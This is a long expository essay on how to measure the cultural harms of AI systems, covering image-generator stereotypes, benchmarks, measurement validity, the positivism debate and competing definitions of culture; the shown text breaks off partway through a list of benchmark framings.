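# Measuring the cultural harms of AI: how to define culture, measure cultural erasure and avoid positivism

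## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Companies in a handful of countries build most of the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that people elsewhere use to write, translate, draw and look things up. Cultural harm loosely means the damage such a system may do to a people through how it handles their culture, including their language, history, customs and beliefs, and the picture others form of them. Researchers have documented many faults in how AI systems handle culture. How to measure the harm is less settled, because it requires first defining the culture and what fair treatment of it would look like.

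In *AI's Regimes of Representation*, Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023) used image generators, which turn a written request (a prompt) into a picture. Given the prompt "People spending their day in Peshawar", Stable Diffusion and DALL-E returned dusty streets and signs of poverty. Peshawar is an old trading city in north-west Pakistan. One Pakistani participant had hoped to see its markets, frescoes and old woodwork, but said, "What I received was a dusty street with a few rickshaws."

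Qadri and colleagues ran focus groups with 36 people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh well, and showed them four images per prompt. The participants found the pictures wrong and could often give reasons. The study did not aim to measure how often such pictures appear, and four images per prompt would be too few to do so. All the participants spoke English, and the researchers suspect that the group leaned towards the urban upper class.

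Measuring frequency requires a larger sample. *GeoDiv* (Basu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) generated 160,000 images of ordinary things such as houses, cars and stoves in 16 countries, not including Pakistan, using three versions of Stable Diffusion and a model called FLUX.1-dev. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rated how wealthy and how well kept each scene looked, on scales from 1 to 5. It rated scenes of India, Nigeria and Colombia as poor and worn, and gave its highest ratings to those of the United States, Britain and Japan. About 77% of the pictures of cars in Nigeria had a dirt or gravel road in the background, while 85% of the American ones had a paved road. The wealth ratings agreed fairly well with those of people from the countries shown, but no raters from Nigeria were available, so that check is missing for one of the lowest-rated countries.

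Counting dirt roads still doesn't settle what a good picture of Peshawar would contain. Pakistani participants in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025) argued over this. One asked whether the group really wanted AI to "wash away our sins" and leave out the electricity poles. Another thought that ambassadors would want whitewashed pictures, but that the people in the room wanted the poles and the stray cats. Basu and colleagues also had to choose an ideal, and they chose a full range from poverty to luxury rather than prosperity everywhere. Their choice is defensible, but they could not have derived it from the images alone.

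### Cultural incongruency, five harms and three tasks

In December 2022, three researchers at Google, Prabhakaran, Qadri and Hutchinson, had put the general problem to their field in *Cultural Incongruencies in Artificial Intelligence*, a three-page argument with no experiments. They wrote it for *Cultures in AI/AI in Culture*, an online workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The workshop's organisers wanted short, provocative position papers and published no proceedings. So the paper sets out an agenda, and its claims about harm are mostly about what may happen.

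On this account, culture enters an AI system at two points. During development, it comes in through the data, since web text and images record how particular people speak, dress and behave, and through the developers, who decide how to label the data and what counts as knowledge or a good result. During use, it comes in through the people who interact with the system, since whether a gesture is rude, a sentence offensive or a picture indecent depends on who interprets it. A *cultural incongruency* is a mismatch between the assumptions built into the system and those of the people among whom it operates. An engineer could not find one by inspecting the system alone, because the same model may fit one society well and another badly.

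Prabhakaran and colleagues name five harms that such mismatches may cause:

- *Cultural barriers* arise when a system works worse for some cultures than for others. A vision system may fail to recognise a woomera, an Australian spear thrower, in a photograph.
- *Imposing hegemonic classifications* means sorting other people's lives into the developers' own categories. The paper gives no case under this heading, but one from its later pages fits: tests for racial bias often rely on American identity terms such as "African American", which miss the lines along which other societies discriminate.
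- *Safety gaps* open when protective measures do not travel. Content moderation may let through an insult that only speakers in one region would recognise.
- *Violating cultural values* covers output that breaks a community's norms even though most outsiders would see nothing wrong with it, such as text that mixes sacred words with profane ones.
- *Cultural erasure* is the loss of a people's knowledge, history or identity through omission, trivialisation or simplification. Their example is an image generator that draws a mosque when someone asks for a symbol of Islam, as though Islam had no politics, art or history outside worship.

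The headings in the list overlap. When Qadri and colleagues gave DALL-E the prompt "Heer Ranjha", the title of a Punjabi love story about a couple from the countryside, it drew a man who looked like a monarch and left out the woman. This could be a barrier, because the system failed at a task it manages for Sherlock Holmes, or it could be erasure. The 2022 paper has no rule for deciding, and the choice affects what one would measure. One could measure a barrier with something like an error rate compared across cultures, but identifying erasure requires a judgement about what the image should have shown.

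The paper then sets three tasks for measuring these harms. The first is to define culture in observable terms "without falling into the trap of positivism", which here means treating culture as a fixed quantity with one correct value that any neutral observer could measure. The second is to build metrics for "complex phenomena like cultural erasure" that rest on sound theory and that the communities concerned help to drive. The third is to trace how an incongruency leads to real harm to what the paper calls cultural systems, roughly the people, practices and institutions that make a culture, pass it on and live from it. The paper adds that AI researchers cannot do this alone and will need both those communities and the scholars who have long studied culture and technology.

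The tasks depend on one another. A metric for erasure depends on how its makers defined culture, and a bad score describes only the AI system unless researchers can link it to what happens in people's lives.

### Models, benchmarks and representational harm

Most of the systems in question are language models or image generators. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is trained on an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the web. Its developers adjust its internal numbers until it becomes good at guessing the next word. In further rounds of training, people write or grade sample answers, and the model learns to hold a conversation. The model tends to repeat whatever is often repeated about a place in its training text. The graders also influence its answers, and Prabhakaran and colleagues object that developers often treat graders as interchangeable, whatever their background.

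Image generators learn from captioned pictures. Many, including Stable Diffusion, start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture that fits the prompt remains. Several commercial services now also use a language model to rewrite the user's prompt before the image model receives it. Liu, Janowicz and Karimi (2026), in *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation*, studied this arrangement by asking OpenAI's models, thirty times each, to "Generate an image of Vienna". In one session, the language model GPT-4o expanded those five words into a paragraph that named St Stephen's Cathedral and the State Opera. The resulting picture showed both in a single view, although nobody standing at that spot could see them together. The pictures repeatedly showed the same few landmarks. Older models sometimes showed a more varied Vienna than newer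 ones, although their image quality was poorer.

The rewriting step matters for measurement because cultural bias may come from it rather than from the image model. To test the two separately, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, gave two open image models with no rewriting step both the original prompts and the versions that OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 service had rewritten in April 2026. Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of Australia, and pubs and cobblestones of Britain, only with the rewritten prompts. India was a partial exception because the image models produced bindis and dhotis from the original prompts too, though the rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. The main experiment covered four English-speaking settings, with a smaller follow-up on Switzerland, so how far the findings hold for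 a place like Peshawar is unknown.

The same project includes a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, so anyone can run the same test on a new system and compare the results. Urman and colleagues wrote 280 descriptions of everyday scenes ("a living room") in English with no country named. They then adapted each one to 31 pairings of a language with a place, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian, bringing the total to 8,960 prompts. One of their scores measures how much the rewritten prompt for a given place differs in meaning from the rewritten prompt with no place. In all three commercial systems they tested, the difference was smallest for the United States, which was in effect the default when a prompt named no country.

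Benchmarks are appealing largely because they are easy to repeat, but their scores need interpreting. The largest departure in this test was for Finland, with prompts in Finnish. Another score measures how narrow a range of words the system attaches to a place. It was highest for Swiss and Nordic settings, where at least one of the ten most typical words (such as "snow", "alpine" and "chalet") appeared in 77 to 96% of prompts, whatever their subject. Some Arabic-speaking settings had only middling scores on that measure. Few people would conclude that AI harms the Swiss most, and neither do Urman and colleagues, who call their measures descriptive and leave it to the people depicted to say what a proper depiction would contain.

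The Swiss case presumably involves little or no harm. *Representational harm* is harm done by how a group is depicted or left out, and it includes stereotypes, hateful text and erasure. Researchers distinguish it from the harm of denying someone a resource, as when a bank's software turns down a loan because of the applicant's surname. Unlike the refused loan, a dusty picture of Peshawar has no specific victim or sum of money attached, and how much it matters seems to depend on the other depictions it adds to. An Indian participant in Qadri and colleagues' study described often being asked abroad whether India is full of slums, as in the film *Slumdog Millionaire*. Participants feared that image generators would make such ideas more normal. Their fear is reasonable and comes from experience with older media, but the study did not measure how the generated pictures affected people who saw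 them.

### From a broad idea to a score

Social scientists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly and that people define differently. They call such a thing a *construct*. Erasure is a construct, as *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) points out, because one can only infer it from a system's output, and people working in different cultural settings are likely to disagree about what the word should cover. (NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of AI that deals with language.)

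In *Measurement Validity* (2001), the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier offered a way to organise such disagreements by distinguishing four levels. The top level, the *background concept*, is the full range of meanings that people attach to a word. The *systematised concept* is the explicit definition that a particular researcher adopts, and moving from the background concept to this definition is called systematisation. The *indicators* are the procedures that sort or grade actual cases, and moving from the definition to these procedures is called operationalisation. The *scores* are the results that the procedures produce.

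For example, the background concept of democracy includes elections, free speech, equality before the law, popular participation and much else. A researcher might systematise it narrowly, as a system in which voters can remove their government. An indicator could then score a country 1 once a governing party has lost an election and left office, and 0 until then. Botswana held regular multi-party elections after independence in 1966, but the same party governed until 2024, so this indicator would score it 0 for those 58 years.

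Someone who finds that absurd may accept the definition but think the rule applies it poorly, since voters in Botswana could have removed their government at any time and chose not to. Or they may think the definition itself is too narrow, since a researcher who cared about free speech and fair courts would not have looked only at who wins elections. A better rule could resolve the first objection, but more data on election results would not resolve the second.

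Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapted the scheme to AI, renaming the lower levels "measurement instruments" and "measurements". Their worked example is text that demeans social groups. A team might choose which groups to cover, define demeaning text by certain patterns of language, such as likening a group to animals or to a disease, have people mark each occurrence, and add up the marks. If the list of patterns omits common slurs, more careful marking will not help, because the gap is in the definition. Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers tend to skip the definition, which leaves the important choices inside a classifier or a set of instructions to annotators, where few outsiders can find or dispute them. When the definition is stated openly, members of the group concerned can argue about it without knowing how to program.

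The street pictures fit the same scheme. Basu and colleagues began with a broad worry about how image generators portray the world, and systematised part of it as the wealth and upkeep visible in a scene. Their indicator was a rating by Gemini 2.5 Flash on a five-point scale. Its wealth ratings tracked those of human raters with a rank correlation of 0.76 (1 would be perfect agreement in order), which is decent evidence that they measure visible wealth. The correlation doesn't show whether visible wealth was the right thing to measure, and the participant who missed Peshawar's frescoes and woodwork might well say that it was not.

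Adcock and Collier's scheme assumes that someone can write the definition down. In the workshops behind *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, South Asian participants often recognised at once that a picture was wrong but struggled to explain why. Several could say only that "there's a vibe". If people can't put part of what they know about their own culture into words, some of that knowledge will be lost in the first step, from the background concept to a written definition, before anyone has counted anything.

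## What positivism means here, and what measuring without it requires

Critics of AI evaluation often blame positivism when a definition or score leaves out part of what people know about their own culture. Prabhakaran and colleagues warned against positivism in 2022 without explaining the term, though they added that culture is "not a static variable" but a system that people keep passing on and changing. The word has an older meaning and a looser modern one, and someone who builds cultural metrics may be a positivist in the modern sense while sharing almost none of the original positivists' beliefs.

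### From Comte to AI evaluation

The French philosopher Auguste Comte (1798–1857) founded positivism as a philosophical and political movement. According to The Blackwell Encyclopedia of Sociology (2020), he hoped that an objective science of society would help people master social problems, as natural science was helping them master nature. In his theory of history, people first explain the world through gods, then through abstract ideas, and finally through relations among observed facts. John Stuart Mill summarized the doctrine as holding that we can know the laws that phenomena follow, but not their inner nature or ultimate causes (reproduced in The Victorian Web's *Positivism or the Positive Philosophy*).

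Neopositivism eclipsed Comte's movement in the twentieth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Auguste Comte*. The neopositivists, also called logical positivists, are best known for their work in Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s. They held that a statement about the world is meaningful only if observation could in principle count for or against it. Some hoped to base science on "protocol sentences", bare reports of what someone observed at a particular time and place.

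In AI evaluation, "positivism" has a looser sense. *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* applies it to researchers who treat representation as objective, stable across time and contexts, and quantifiable. For example, some researchers run an automatic skin-tone classifier over generated pictures of people and use the range of tones to measure diversity. This makes sense only if skin tone is a good proxy for race and race is the main social division in every society. In much of South Asia, religion, caste or language may matter more.

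Humr and Canan (2025), in *You Can't Get There From Here*, define positivism more broadly, as the assumption that reality is independent of the mind and that a researcher can discover it. This definition is too broad to serve as a criticism by itself, since anyone who checks a picture for a misspelt street sign makes the same assumption. The critics object to the further belief that "how well this picture represents Peshawar" has one correct value, which any neutral observer could determine. Few makers of metrics state this belief, and the critics infer it from their methods, such as scoring a picture by its similarity to reference photographs. But someone could use reference photographs merely because they are convenient, so whether the criticism is fair depends largely on how people interpret the score.

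### Counting and positivism are separate things

Comte recommended a historical method for studying society, as Lander University's *Chapter 8. "Positive Philosophy" by August Comte* points out, so even the original positivism was not simply a preference for numbers. A study can be positivist in the modern sense without using numbers. For example, a researcher might interview thirty people in Lahore to find out "the Punjabi view" of a picture. If most of them like it, and the researcher decides that the others misunderstood the question and reports that Punjabis approve, the researcher has assumed one correct reading and discarded the evidence against it.

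Counts can also help to represent several views at once. In the doctoral thesis *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) built a benchmark on the World Values Survey, in which people in many countries answer the same questions about religion, family and politics. The benchmark compares the probabilities that a model assigns to all the possible answers with the proportions of people who chose each answer in each country, without treating any country's answers as the correct ones. On whether one would object to having homosexual neighbours, the model's answers were closest to those of Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those of the Netherlands.

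Johnson also found that the wording of a question greatly affected the answers. In May 2022, Google's LaMDA gave divergent answers to a question about family depending on whether it used "important", "not important" or "unimportant". The benchmark therefore averages over several phrasings of each question. The models in the thesis are long out of date, so the comparison with Russia and Vietnam shows nothing about current ones. The method, though, is heavily quantitative without assuming a single right answer. Its main weakness is that it treats each country as a unit.

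### The interpretivist argument

*Interpretivism* is the view that social life consists of meanings, which one must interpret in context. Applied to cultural metrics, it gives an argument in four steps:

1. Culture consists of meanings.
2. What something means depends on its context and on who is interpreting it.
3. Anyone who gives a single score for how well an output represents a culture assumes that there is one correct reading of that output.
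4. So a single score misses the thing it was supposed to measure.

The usual illustration is a wink, which the anthropologist Clifford Geertz borrowed from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle for *The Interpretation of Cultures* (1973). Two boys quickly close their right eyes, one because of a twitch and the other to signal to a friend. A third boy closes his eye to make fun of the second boy's clumsy wink, and later practises the parody at home in front of a mirror. Geertz notes that a camera or "a believer in protocol sentences" would record the same movement every time.

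Ryle used the term *thin description* for a bare report, such as that a boy is contracting his eyelids. A *thick description* explains whether the boy is twitching, conspiring, mocking or rehearsing. AI evaluations can differ in the same way. A thin evaluation of a generated wedding picture might check whether the bride wears red, while a thick one would ask people who hold such weddings what they make of this bride in this dress.

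Geertz presents the view that culture consists of meanings as a choice of definition. He had counted eleven definitions of culture in one chapter of a well-regarded textbook, and concluded that "it is necessary to choose". His definition suits pictures and stories, but it suits other failures less well. If a speech recogniser can't transcribe a dialect, an ordinary count of wrong words describes much of the problem. The argument therefore applies mainly to representation, and is a weaker objection to using error rates to measure the failures that Prabhakaran and colleagues call cultural barriers.

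Geertz also denies that these meanings are hidden inside people's heads. A wink works because both boys know the code, so its meaning is public and an outsider can investigate it. Geertz dismisses the debate over whether culture is "subjective" or "objective", and notes that "positivist!" was one of the insults exchanged in it.

The eyelid example shows that meaning depends on context. *Against 'softmaxing' culture* (2025) goes further and argues for starting with the question "when is culture?" rather than "what is culture?", since the same object or custom may matter culturally in one situation and not in another.

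Dependence on the interpreter is harder to define. People sometimes misread winks, so one viewer's reading can't always be as good as another's. Geertz's main example comes from the highlands of Morocco in 1912. Robbers attacked a Jewish trader called Cohen and killed two of his guests. A traditional trade pact entitled Cohen to several times the value of his stolen goods, and with the help of a local sheikh he obtained five hundred sheep from the robbers' tribe. French soldiers heard him coming back with the flock, refused to believe his explanation, decided that he was spying for rebels, and put him in prison. The French were wrong about what the sheep meant, even though everyone could have agreed on how many there were.

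Similarly, a banknote has value only because people treat it as valuable, but one person who doubts its value can't make it worthless. Meanings can depend on people in general without being up to each individual.

Geertz judges an interpretation by whether it sorts winks from twitches, and real winks from mocking ones. He warns against trusting an account because it is coherent, since "there is nothing so coherent as a paranoid's delusion or a swindler's story". *From annotation to reasoning* (Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen, 2026) adds a test from literary scholarship: people who disagree about a reading can still agree on how well its author has supported it. In a story by Karen Blixen, the narrator compares an old woman's arrival in Copenhagen to entering the "new Jerusalem". One reader may take this as a hint of her approaching death, and another as a gentle joke about how she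 would inspect heaven. Both can point to evidence in the text, and the two readings can coexist. Both readers would still agree that a reading based on an invented quotation fails.

### Twenty raters and one average

The remaining premise, that a single score assumes one correct reading, is easier to test with numbers. Suppose twenty people from Peshawar rate a generated street scene from 1 (a bad representation) to 5 (a good one). Ten give it 5 and ten give it 1. The mean is 3, although nobody chose 3. The mean would also be 3 if all twenty had been indifferent and rated it 3.

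Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, use a person's height to explain when averaging works. Each measurement with a ruler equals the true height plus an error:

*measurement = true height + error*

If measurements are as likely to be too high as too low, their errors cancel, and the average gets closer to the true height as measurements accumulate. Even measuring height involves some choices, such as whether to count shoes, and the errors do not always cancel. On dating websites, for example, both men and women overstate their height, men by more.

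Applying the same model to the twenty ratings gives an estimated true quality of about 3, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2 to 4. With two thousand raters split in the same way, the interval would shrink to between 2.9 and 3.1. More data would therefore make the estimate more precise, even though no rater thinks the picture is a 3.

One can check whether the model fits by asking the same people again a few weeks later. If their differences were like a ruler's errors, many of the fives and ones would change places. If the same ten people give the picture a 5 again, a better model is:

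*rating = overall mean + lasting difference of this rater + passing error*

In the example, the lasting difference is +2 for ten people and −2 for the other ten, and the passing error is close to zero. Almost all the variation is therefore real disagreement, which would count as noise under the height model. Data can partly settle whether a particular average hides several readings, and checking takes little effort.

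Using a mean is not always a mistake, however. A statistician can report that the average household in a country contains 2.3 people without claiming that any such household exists. Likewise, "these twenty people gave the picture 3 on average" is true and might be useful. The mistake is to shorten it to "the picture scores 3 for cultural accuracy". The premise is therefore false as a general claim, but it holds for scores that people present as the quality of the output itself.

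### What a non-positivist report would contain

A better report on the same picture might read like this (the details are as invented as the ratings):

> A named model produced the picture on a stated date from the prompt "a street in Peshawar". Ten people rated it 5 and ten rated it 1. Three weeks later, nineteen of the twenty gave the same rating as before. All twenty noticed that the shop signs were gibberish. The high raters said they pass wires and rickshaws like these on their way to work. Most of the low raters agreed that such streets exist, but said foreigners never see anything else of the city. When the researchers said the picture would accompany a local news story about power cuts, seven of the low raters raised their scores. When they said it would open a chapter in a foreign schoolbook, four of the high raters lowered theirs. Eight of the high raters and three of the low raters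 live in Peshawar.

The report contains more numbers than the mean alone, and it shows that the two groups hardly disagree about what the street looks like. They disagree about the effect the picture would have on a particular audience, which the original question had left open. The developers can fix the gibberish signs without taking sides. The difference between raters who live in different places is only a lead to follow up, because with groups this small, a gap of that size would appear by chance about one time in fourteen.

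Keeping the signs apart from the rest follows a proposal by Hershcovich and colleagues. They separately judge whether a response contains identifiable errors, how well the evidence supports its interpretation, and how plausible evaluators find that interpretation. They propose keeping each evaluator's assessment and reasons, and recording one person's uncertainty separately from disagreement between people. When two readings can both be right, evaluators grade each one separately instead of dividing a fixed amount of belief between them. Hershcovich and colleagues designed this method for literary scholars assessing language models, and say its reliability still needs testing.

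Such a report takes a lot of work, and it would be impractical to question twenty people twice about each of the 160,000 images in *GeoDiv*. The report also doesn't settle what the developers should do about the disagreement. Someone still has to decide whether the wires stay in, but they will know who objects and why.

### Construct validation as a reply

Many social scientists would say that the interpretivist argument is an argument against bad measurement, and that their fields have long had ways to detect it. Jacobs and Wallach collect these methods for computer scientists. They begin with *reliability*, which means that similar inputs give similar results. A measure of teaching quality based on pupils' test results gave one respected New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching rarely changes that much in a year, so the score probably reflected something else.

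*Validity* concerns whether the results mean what people take them to mean, and whether they are useful. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects. The right-hand column below applies each one to an imagined score for pictures of Peshawar.

| Validity | General question | Question about the Peshawar score |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Would residents find the ranking of pictures absurd? |
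| Content | Does the procedure cover the whole idea and nothing else? | Does it reward visible wealth but ignore markets and woodwork? |
| Convergent | Do the results agree with sound measures of the same thing? | Do they match the views of residents who discussed the pictures at length? |
| Discriminant | Do the results pick up something else by accident? | Do sharper pictures score higher whatever they show? |
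| Predictive | Do the results predict related facts that the measure left out? | Do users in Peshawar complain more about low-scoring pictures? |
| Hypothesis | Do the results support interesting claims about the idea? | Do places with little material online score worse? |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the results? | Do developers start putting frescoes on every street? |

A failure in American health care shows why one check is not enough. Some health systems used a program to choose patients for extra care, with predicted costs as a stand-in for need. Obermeyer and colleagues, whose study Jacobs and Wallach discuss, found that only 18% of the patients selected by one such program were Black. Black patients had lower costs than white patients with comparable needs because they had less access to care. The program could have predicted costs perfectly and still failed the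 people who needed help. Comparing it with another cost-based program wouldn't have exposed the problem, because both would have had the same flaw.

Jacobs and Wallach are hardly positivists in the modern sense. They write that measurement rests on assumptions and is "never objective", and they treat validity as a matter of degree. For contested ideas such as fairness, they require researchers to say which definition they are using, but don't require everyone to agree on it. *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (2026) takes a similar approach to culture. It first defines "cultural intelligence" as a set of capabilities across cultural domains, then gives each capability a set of indicators that other researchers can extend.

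This reply answers most of the interpretivist case but leaves a gap for cultural ratings. Jacobs and Wallach leave out agreement between raters because they consider it less relevant to quantitative methods. Researchers who check it often treat low agreement as a sign of poor reliability. For the street scene, that would lead them to rewrite the instructions or replace some raters until the disagreement went away, even though it was the most informative result. Validation helps here only if the researchers first ask whether the raters should agree.

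### In defence of thin description

*The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* cites two anthropologists who defend thin description. Annelise Riles studied phenomena spread across so many places and cultures that no researcher could understand every setting deeply, and she wrote of "the limits of thickness". John Jackson valued thin description as a "baseline empiricism", a factual starting point for further inquiry.

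Both points carry over to AI. To find out whether a new version of a model draws fewer dusty streets, researchers need to count simple features across many images. Thick accounts also need thin facts, because if the boy's eyelid never moved, there was no wink to interpret. Geertz himself insists that researchers attend to behaviour "with some exactness". Thin checks are also easier for outsiders to repeat than rich interpretations, which may depend heavily on the writer's imagination.

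The same work, which drew on workshops in South Asia, recommends both kinds of evaluation. One sensible way to combine them is to have people from the culture say which features matter and why, count those features at scale, and then take the results back to those people. Counting goes wrong when researchers choose a feature because software can detect it easily and only afterwards decide that it represents the culture.

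### Two programmes from 2026

Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Hermeneutics*, want to rebuild AI evaluation around interpretation. *Hermeneutics* is the theory and practice of interpreting texts and other works. One of its central ideas is a circle: a reader uses a line to understand the poem, then uses the poem to understand the line again, and so on. Kommers and colleagues complain that AI researchers treat culture as a variable to measure, when it is really a space in which people make and dispute meaning. They name three difficulties that follow:

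- *Situatedness* means that meaning arises only in a context. *Huckleberry Finn* reads differently today than it did in nineteenth-century America.
- *Plurality* means that several interpretations can be valid at once. What one community calls bias may be what another calls its values.
- *Ambiguity* means that interpretations conflict, and that this is often worth preserving. A poem with only one possible reading would be a poorer poem.

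They draw three principles for benchmarks from this. Testing should be iterative, running over many exchanges, because a single prompt shows little. It should include people and examine what they and the system produce together. It should also measure the cultural context as well as the model's output. Some existing work does part of this. In one set of tests, behaviour that people would interpret as social, such as building a relationship with the user, appeared only after several turns, so a one-question test would have missed it.

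The paper presents an argument but no experiment, and its examples are less radical than its principles. One example is a benchmark that contrasts Chinese and American norms for viewers of AI-generated videos. Sorting viewers by nationality looks very much like treating culture as a variable. Kommers and colleagues also conclude that no comprehensive test of cultural output is possible, but they say little about how a developer should choose between two models when the contextual tests give conflicting results.

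In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) start from a similar idea of culture but are far more confident about measuring it. They side with the interpretivists in treating culture as a system of shared meaning, and argue that AI methods can measure such a system.

Their main tool is the *embedding*, a long list of numbers that a model learns for each word or image. Items that appear in similar contexts get similar lists, so researchers can treat the lists as positions in a space and measure the distances between them. To find a cultural dimension such as class, they take pairs of words like "rich" and "poor", subtract one position from the other in each pair, and average the results to get a direction. They then see where other words fall along it. Using this method, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans found in 2019 that golf leans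 towards affluence and boxing away from it, and that the basic dimensions of class changed little over the twentieth century, even as the markers of class shifted.

This counts against the idea that measuring something in numbers reduces it to a single reading. In newer models, a word's position depends on the text around it, so "American" can have different positions in left-wing and right-wing writing. The approach has also passed some tests of prediction. GPT-3, whose training data came from before the COVID-19 pandemic, predicted the attitudes and arguments that Republicans and Democrats later produced about vaccine mandates. Evans is an author of both that study and the one on class, so the case comes partly from people who developed the methods. Still, predicting later events correctly is good evidence that the models had captured something real about partisan thinking.

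It is mainly evidence of predictive validity for patterns across large groups, though. Guilbeault and colleagues accept that language models reproduce the variety of individual views poorly, because they compress many people's words into common patterns, but argue that forecasting broad trends doesn't require that variety. They suggest that the stereotypes a model has learned may even help it forecast those trends. That may well be right for forecasting, but a method that is good at detecting a stereotype of Peshawar could still be a bad way to judge what a fair picture would show. It might rate a dusty street as highly typical, which is the portrayal the participants complained about. People who have written little online would also contribute little to the data.

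The two programmes conflict less than their language suggests, since an embedding can show which associations are common in a body of text, while only the people concerned can say whether an association is welcome in a particular setting. They disagree mainly about how much of culture the common patterns capture. Guilbeault and colleagues deny that they want to reduce culture to its geometry, and they undermine one positivist assumption themselves. Their playfully named uncertainty principle holds that the more precisely AI tools fix a culture's position, the less reliably they predict where it is heading, because people also use these tools to write, recommend and persuade. The principle is only an analogy with physics, but if it is even roughly right, someone who measures a culture with these tools is no longer a neutral observer of something stable.

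### Conditions for escaping the charge

A measure of cultural harm can use numbers without being positivist if the people who make and use it meet these conditions:

- They state which understanding of the culture, and of good representation, they adopted, and who chose it.
- They record errors of fact separately from judgements about meaning.
- They keep individual ratings and the reasons for them, and treat disagreement as error only after checking that it is.
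- They say whose judgements the score summarises, about which model and for what use, and claim nothing beyond that.
- They test several kinds of validity, including what happens once people act on the score.
- They let the people depicted challenge the categories as well as the ratings, and change the measure when a challenge succeeds.

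## Definitions of culture and the proxies that stand in for it

Researchers who test AI on culture seldom say what they take culture to be. Muhammad Farid Adilazuarda and colleagues read 90 studies of language models and culture and found that none explicitly defined the word, as MBZUAI's *Culture and bias in LLMs* (2024) reports. (MBZUAI is a university in Abu Dhabi that specialises in AI.) In effect, each study's test questions became its definition. Social scientists have plenty of definitions to lend. Two anthropologists had already found 164 by 1952, according to Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*

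Instead of defining culture, many researchers use a *proxy*, an easily recorded feature such as country or language. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, examined 57 papers on culture and language technology from 2022 to 2024 and found that 36% used nationality. In 37% of the papers, the researchers warned that their own proxy was too narrow or too coarse. Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen (2025), in *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP*, reviewed 127 publications and found the same reliance on national borders and standard languages. They offer a working definition of culture as the "collective ideas, shared language, and social practices" that people develop by interacting. This definition excludes very little, so a researcher who adopts it still has to decide what to count.

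### Five ideas of culture

Nowruz, the new year festival that people in Iran, Azerbaijan and several other countries celebrate in spring, shows how much depends on that decision.

A culture can be defined as a *list of traits*, such as foods, clothes, holidays and customs. Lists are the easiest thing to test, since a tester could ask a model what belongs on the haft-sin, a table with seven items whose Persian names begin with the same letter, and mark the answer right or wrong. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the anthropologist Franz Boas was already arguing against such lists in 1911, because he thought that a custom made sense only in its own history and setting.

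A tester who defines culture as *shared values* needs a survey to measure it. The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede called culture "the collective programming of the mind" that sets one group apart from another, a definition that *Against 'softmaxing' culture* singles out for criticism. Hofstede scored countries on six dimensions, including individualism and "power distance", the degree to which people accept hierarchy. For Nowruz, a tester might ask people how strongly they feel obliged to visit their elders, then compare the national averages.

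Defining culture as Geertz's *web of meanings* makes interpretations measurable. If a nephew does not visit this year, for example, a researcher can ask what his absence conveys and how many of his relatives would take it that way. Answering this requires thick description. But the anthropologists Akhil Gupta and James Ferguson complained in 1997 that people who read each culture as a text with its own logic still picture the world as a "mosaic of separate cultures".

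The sociologist Erving Goffman treated social life as a performance, which suggests that people make culture as they interact. Zhou and colleagues borrow an example from research in an American high school. Lupe asks Patricia, who is from a rival gang, what she is looking at. Lupe asks in Spanish, but Patricia answers in English, telling her not to bother because her Spanish isn't good enough. The girls disagree about whether Lupe can claim to be Mexican, but by fighting over Lupe's Spanish they both confirm that Spanish matters to the claim. A researcher with this idea of culture would look for moments when people assert, enforce or reject a norm, perhaps in online comment threads.

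Finally, some anthropologists regard culture as a *contested construction*. The collection *Writing Culture* (1986) popularised the view that people who describe a culture help to create it. A researcher who takes this view could measure disputes and authorship, such as who calls Nowruz an Iranian festival, who objects, and whose version reaches the training data.

A researcher can use several of these ideas of culture at once, but they lead to very different ways of treating disagreement. If two Iranians disagree about Nowruz, a researcher testing answers against a list must decide who is wrong, while one studying culture as performance can study the disagreement itself.

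### Abu-Lughod's objection to the word

Lila Abu-Lughod, in *Writing Against Culture* (1991), went further and objected to the word itself, calling culture "the essential tool for making other". To explain how a group differs, an anthropologist first has to treat it as having a clear boundary, and the explanation then gives readers reason to think the boundary was always there. She argued that anthropologists therefore help to produce and maintain the differences they set out to understand.

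Abu-Lughod's evidence came largely from two groups that *Writing Culture* had left out, feminists and "halfies". Halfies, as she uses the word, are people whose national or cultural identity is mixed because of migration, foreign education or parentage. A halfie who studies her father's village can't easily separate "we" from "they".

The objection applies to any AI test that scores each country separately, since this suggests that countries are distinct, uniform groups. But without separate scores, nobody could show that a model is less accurate about Ethiopia than about the United States. It seems reasonable to keep the country categories for detecting unequal service, but to be much more careful about using them to describe what Ethiopians are like.

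### Four framings and six faults

AlKhamissi and colleagues chose 20 benchmarks by hand and read them closely to see which ideas of culture they contained. They found four framings:

- *Culture as knowledge* consists of facts, traditions and symbols that a model can recall. CulturalBench, a set of questions that people wrote and checked, belongs here.
- *Culture as preference* consists of attitudes that a group shares. NormAd, for example, tests how models judge everyday etiquette in 75 countries.
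- *Culture as dynamics* is something people do in a particular setting, through stories, conversation or displays of emotion.
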